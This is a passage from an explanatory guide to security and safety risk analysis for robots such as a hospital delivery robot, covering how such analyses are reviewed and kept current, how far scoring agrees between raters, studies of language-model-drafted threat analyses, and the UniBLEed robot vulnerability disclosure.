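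A European maker with an excellent TCV table could therefore be unable to sell a new model that an American maker could sell with no table. The US Department of War can grant an exception, but *Covered List Roundup*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that applicants must commit to moving production to the United States.

Country of origin is a reasonable proxy for the threat of a foreign government forcing a supplier to tamper with its robots, but a poor one for vulnerabilities. For example, the Vision 60, the robot dog whose control page needed no password, comes from an American company.

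The rule could also make some robots less safe. It doesn't affect models that already have authorisation, and Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that these are allowed to receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029. If that permission ended then, American hospitals could have robots whose makers weren't allowed to fix known flaws.

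### Which documents one table can serve

Suppose the hospital robot's maker sells it in the EU in 2028. The illustrative table below shows how much of the paperwork the TCV table and its inventory would cover.

| Document | What the table supplies | What the maker must add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment for the Machinery Regulation | AI-related hazards, controls and residual risks | Hazards such as trapped fingers, electric shocks and battery fires |
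| Description of safety functions that use sensor data | Versions, training data and known limits | How the maker developed and tested them |
| Risk assessment for the Cyber Resilience Act | Attacks, weaknesses and controls | Ordinary software flaws, and how the product meets each legal requirement |
| SBOM | Names of models, suppliers and the main software | A machine-readable list of software components |
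| Instructions for the hospital | Residual risks that staff need to know about | Operation, maintenance and training |
| Incident report | Affected assets, their owners and likely harm | What happened, when, and what the maker has done |
| Declaration of conformity | Nothing directly | A signed statement that the product meets the law |

The table is most useful for the two risk assessments. One column records whether each cause is accidental or deliberate, so the maker can select only the attacks for the Cyber Resilience Act and use every row for the Machinery Regulation. Another column should give the legal requirement that each control helps to meet. The speed limit could then appear in both assessments but be described only once.

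The maker shouldn't copy the residual-risk entries straight into the instructions, because anyone who picked up the manual on the ward could then read about unfixed security flaws.

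## Checking an analysis and keeping it current

Someone who didn't write the hospital robot's table should check it before the maker shows it to an assessor or a hospital. Reading it from top to bottom isn't enough, because the worst problem may be missing even if every row makes sense. In a small company, the reviewer may have to be an engineer from another project.

### A reviewer's procedure

The reviewer starts by tracing each control back to a row in the tables. Suppose the robot has software that flags unusual camera images, but no row mentions it. Either the team forgot to write down the threat, or the robot doesn't need the software.

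Next, the reviewer traces each high-scoring row to a tested control. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) reviews earlier work on vehicle threat analysis and finds that it ends with goals, requirements or design patterns. The system's builder then has to turn these into rules at particular points in the network. For the radio takeover, the reviewer should be able to trace the row to the pairing requirement, then to the setting on the robot's radio, and finally to a dated report from people who tried to bypass it. If the trail stops at "use authenticated pairing", the row should keep its original score of 7.5.

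Tracing checks only that the table is consistent. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an AI-based STPA tool that analysed itself and listed 156 unsafe control actions. Each was linked to a hazard and a safety constraint, but the software creates those links automatically, so they are not evidence that the list of hazards is complete.

To find missing rows, the reviewer picks assets at random and works out the threats to each one before reading the team's entries. With the radio and the signing key added, the inventory has 13 assets. Suppose the team's entries omit a serious threat for three of them. A random sample of four misses all three with probability 10/13 × 9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10, or 29%, so it has a 71% chance of including at least one. A sample of six raises that chance to 88%, though the reviewer still has to think of the missing threat once the asset is picked.

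A reviewer who only samples entries from the inventory can't find an asset that is missing from it, such as the maintenance radio before the team added it. The reviewer should therefore also pick a few things on the robot itself, such as an antenna, a socket and a running program, and check whether the inventory lists them.

A second team then scores some of the rows without seeing the first team's scores. A disagreement matters if it would change a decision. With all three controls in place, the radio takeover scores 0.75 injury days a year, assuming that V is 0.1. If the second team put V at 0.15, the score would be about 1.1, which is over the hospital's limit of 1. If the second team also raised V for the tampered update by half, that score would go from 0.25 to about 0.38 and nobody would need to do anything. (All these figures are illustrative.)

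Finally, the reviewer tests a few controls on a robot from the hospital's fleet, because a prototype may have different settings. The speed limit should be tested first, since all three rows depend on it. The reviewer can also check that the robot refuses to install an old model that has a valid signature but a known flaw.

### How much analysts miss

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, watched two teams of automotive experts, one of three people and one of four, each spend up to six hours analysing the same system, which updates a vehicle's software through a phone app. The teams found 12 and 13 correct threats, with only six in common, so each missed about a third of the 19 they found between them.

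The method used earlier to estimate how many hazards STPA and FMEA both missed gives a total of 12 × 13 / 6, or 26 threats, so both teams would have missed about seven. The estimate is rough because the teams used different techniques, one of which deliberately skips less important parts of the system.

That technique starts by identifying the most important assets. The team using it found eight high-priority threats, including all four that the other team found by going through the whole diagram and ranking the threats at the end. This mildly supports starting from assets, as a TCV table does, but only one team used each technique, so the difference could easily be due to the people.

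The team that listed the most threats, 27, had the fewest high-priority ones. For 15 of the 27, it gave neither a realistic attack nor a specific weakness. In one entry, the team wrote little more than that someone could hack the phone.

*Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026), an experiment with 41 participants, grades such entries by how specific they are. Generic scenarios come from a list like STRIDE, outlined ones add some detail, and custom ones are highly specific. "Someone tampers with the detector" is generic, while the hospital robot's row about an intruder on the fleet server is custom. If most of a table is generic, the team probably copied a catalogue without looking closely at the robot.

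Researchers often don't measure how many threats an analysis misses. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) checked participants' threats against a reference list to see how many were correct, but didn't count the ones they had missed. Seven people are too few to give a general figure for omissions. But if two expert teams can differ this much in six hours, it is worth paying for a second opinion on a robot that could break someone's hip.

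### How far scores agree

The best evidence on scoring is about software flaws. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS to rate such flaws. The respondents rated common types of flaw inconsistently, especially on how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether someone other than the attacker has to do something first, and whether the damage spreads to other components.

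Nine months later, 59 of the study's participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. The study was designed to give each person four flaws. If the 68% includes everyone who changed at least one of four ratings, only about a quarter of the individual ratings changed, which would still be a lot for the same people rating the same flaws.

Mistakes had more to do with the scoring system, CVSS, than with the raters' experience. So the hospital robot's team would probably benefit more from clearer rating definitions than from a more senior analyst. The definitions only help if people read them, and 30% of those surveyed had never read the CVSS documents. Although 85% found the system inconsistent, 80% still considered it useful.

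Switching to another scoring system can change the results even more. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared several systems and found that CVSS and EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, agreed no more than they would by chance (kappa = 0.00). The two measure different things, so neither is necessarily wrong, but a team that switches from one to the other shouldn't treat the new ranking as a change in the risks.

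Comparing two risks may be easier than scoring each one. In *The Generation of Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (2021), three researchers judged which flaws were more severe than others. About 11% of the relationships conflicted when one person's sets of judgements were compared with each other, and about 15% when different people's were compared. None of the three was an experienced vulnerability analyst, and the study didn't test whether ordinary scoring would have done worse. Still, it takes only a few minutes to ask the second team which of two rows it would fix first and check whether the scores put them in the same order.

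### Analyses drafted by AI

A language model could write the first draft of a table or act as the second team. Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, tried both with 12 safety and security experts on a project to develop self-driving forestry machines. The researchers ran Llama 2 on their own computers to keep confidential data there, and let it look things up in 33 documents, including a finished risk assessment for a railway.

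Each expert spent 10 to 15 minutes asking the model for help with a risk assessment. They wrote 65 prompts in total, mostly to identify assets and threats or to understand the system. They also judged a complete assessment that the model had written.

None of them rated the assessment as trustworthy. Eight thought parts were inaccurate, and some of its risk figures seemed arbitrary. Five found parts too generic, with assets such as "Software Component" that could belong to any machine. The model also tied each threat to a single component, such as the drone or the shuttle, although an attack on connected machines can affect several at once. A similar draft for the hospital robot might list an intruder as a threat to the fleet server but omit the detector, the planner and the motor software.

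The experts were more positive about using the model as a critic. Nine of the 12 thought it would be useful for finding gaps in an existing assessment, and ten said they would use the tool in their work. One said that even generic suggestions can help, because specialists sometimes miss the obvious.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its results are a poor guide to what current models can do. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested a tool based on GPT-5 on two applications with deliberate flaws. They gave the tool only diagrams and descriptions. An expert then found that the threats it identified covered 65 of the 70 known flaws. A conventional Microsoft tool covered 39 and missed all ten flaws in an AI customer-support feature.

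Combining two runs also increased coverage on the larger application, from 54 of 63 flaws in the better single run to 58. But the researchers developed the GPT-5 tool themselves. They also didn't count irrelevant threats, so a tool could have scored well by listing nearly everything.

The hospital robot's reviewer can use this test because the team already knows of three problems that the original analysis missed or nearly missed: the maintenance radio, the wheelchair gap and the late braking. The reviewer could give an AI tool or a new team the original design without the table and see which of the three they find. Three problems are too few to measure completeness, but a tool that found none of them wouldn't be much use as a reviewer.

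AI seems better at listing threats than at judging them. *GARAGE* (2026) reports 320 experiments with eight models and four real attacks on vehicles. Even without direct information about an attack, the commercial models reconstructed its path with an average score of 59 out of 100. The paper recommends using AI for the first list of threats and having experts verify and rank them. It also warns that output without formal grounding can't serve as evidence of compliance with UN Regulation 155.

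*SAFARI* (2026), a set of 3,000 industrial hazard-analysis cases, likewise found a clear divide between describing hazards and rating risks. Judging controllability was one of the two main difficulties. For the hospital robot, this would mean deciding whether a patient can step aside, and someone who works on the ward is much better placed to judge that.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* compared models from five companies on three hardware systems and found that the thoroughness of their STPA analyses varied more than threefold. It is safest for the team to write its own list first and then ask two different models what is missing, because a team that starts from a model's draft may correct only what is there.

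### Signs of an analysis done for show

Some companies fill in a table only because a customer or regulator wants one. A reviewer can often recognize such a table within an hour, although each of the usual signs can have an innocent explanation.

A column of identical scores can be a sign that someone filled in the table without doing the analysis. Ties can be justified, as in the EU's vehicle assessment, where 14 risks shared the top rating, but they are more suspicious if the reasons given are identical too. The reviewer can ask what would have to change for one row to score higher than its neighbour, which someone who did the analysis should be able to answer.

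Another warning sign is that the analysis records no accepted risks. Every robot that moves has some residual risk, so either someone lowered the scores until every row passed, or managers accepted risks without writing them down. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) explains that, under ISO/SAE 21434, a company that keeps a risk on the basis of assumptions records its reasons as a claim, which it can then monitor. For the pattern that hides a person from the detector, the claim might be that nobody has published a pattern that works on this detector, and an engineer can check that every month.

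The reviewer should also compare the date of each control with the date of its table row. Some controls, such as the robot's brakes, will be older than the table. If all of them are, the analysis didn't change the robot, and the team may have chosen threats to suit the controls it already had.

If there are no dates at all, the reviewer can't make that comparison or tell which version of the detector the scores describe.

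### What should reopen the table

The Cyber Resilience Act will require the maker to keep its risk assessment up to date, but a yearly review would be too slow for most changes. The maker should decide in advance which events should trigger a review of the table. The examples below are illustrative.

| Event | Example | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Version 4.2 of the detector replaces 4.1 | The wheelchair and pattern tests |
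| New training data | The data team adds camera clips from a children's ward | Who could have influenced the clips, and whether the detector still finds adults as well as before |
| Changed operating domain | The robot starts using the lifts | Missing assets, and whether the robot can stop in such a small space |
| New supplier | A different company labels the training pictures | What the new company can change, and who checks its work |
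| Disclosed flaw | A researcher reports a flaw in the lidar's software | Which robots have the affected version |
| Incident or near miss | The robot stops 20 cm from a patient | Its reaction time and braking rate |

The near miss is the easiest to ignore because nobody was hurt. At 0.7 m/s, the robot should stop about 60 cm from a patient if it starts reacting 1.2 metres away. If it stops only 20 cm away, it has travelled about 1 metre instead of 0.6. Either its reaction time has roughly doubled, to 1.1 seconds, or its braking rate has fallen by more than 60%. Either change would affect every row of the tables that relies on the brakes.

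If the table records what each row depends on, a team needs to reopen only the rows that depend on whatever changed. A new detector doesn't affect the radio takeover, for example, and a team that had to rescore the whole table after each monthly update would soon stop doing it.

Some changes happen outside the company. In early December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported a warning from the US National Security Agency that recent discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption systems. The hospital robot's signed updates and radio pairing rely on cryptography, so its maker should check whether the discoveries affect the methods they use.

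Attackers' abilities also change. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used AI to find 38 flaws in three consumer robots and estimated that this took a third to a fifth of the time experts would need. The comparison wasn't a controlled measurement, but it is a good reason to recheck the feasibility points for expertise at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months.

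### The UniBLEed disclosure

A case from 2026 shows how quickly one row can change. The security researcher Olivier Laflamme found flaws, which he called UniBLEed, that let someone nearby take control of Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid robot. Unitree fixed part of the problem in its cloud service in July. Laflamme published his findings on 27 August, and Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published a record of one of the flaws the same day. That record, *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected.

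A day later, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed the flaws. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., but Laflamme said he hadn't checked whether it worked.

Suppose a hospital owned one of these robots. In July, it would probably have had no reason to change its table, because Laflamme hadn't published anything. On 27 August, it should have looked up the robot's firmware version in its inventory, raised the score and kept the robot away from patients and visitors. In September, it should have installed the new firmware but lowered the score only after the maker or an outside tester confirmed the fix. A hospital that reviewed its table only in January would have kept the old score for four months after the flaws became public.

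The hospital delivery robot comes from a different maker, but that maker should still review the robot's radio row in light of the disclosure. It could ask its outside testers to try again to drive the robot from the corridor, this time using the published findings.
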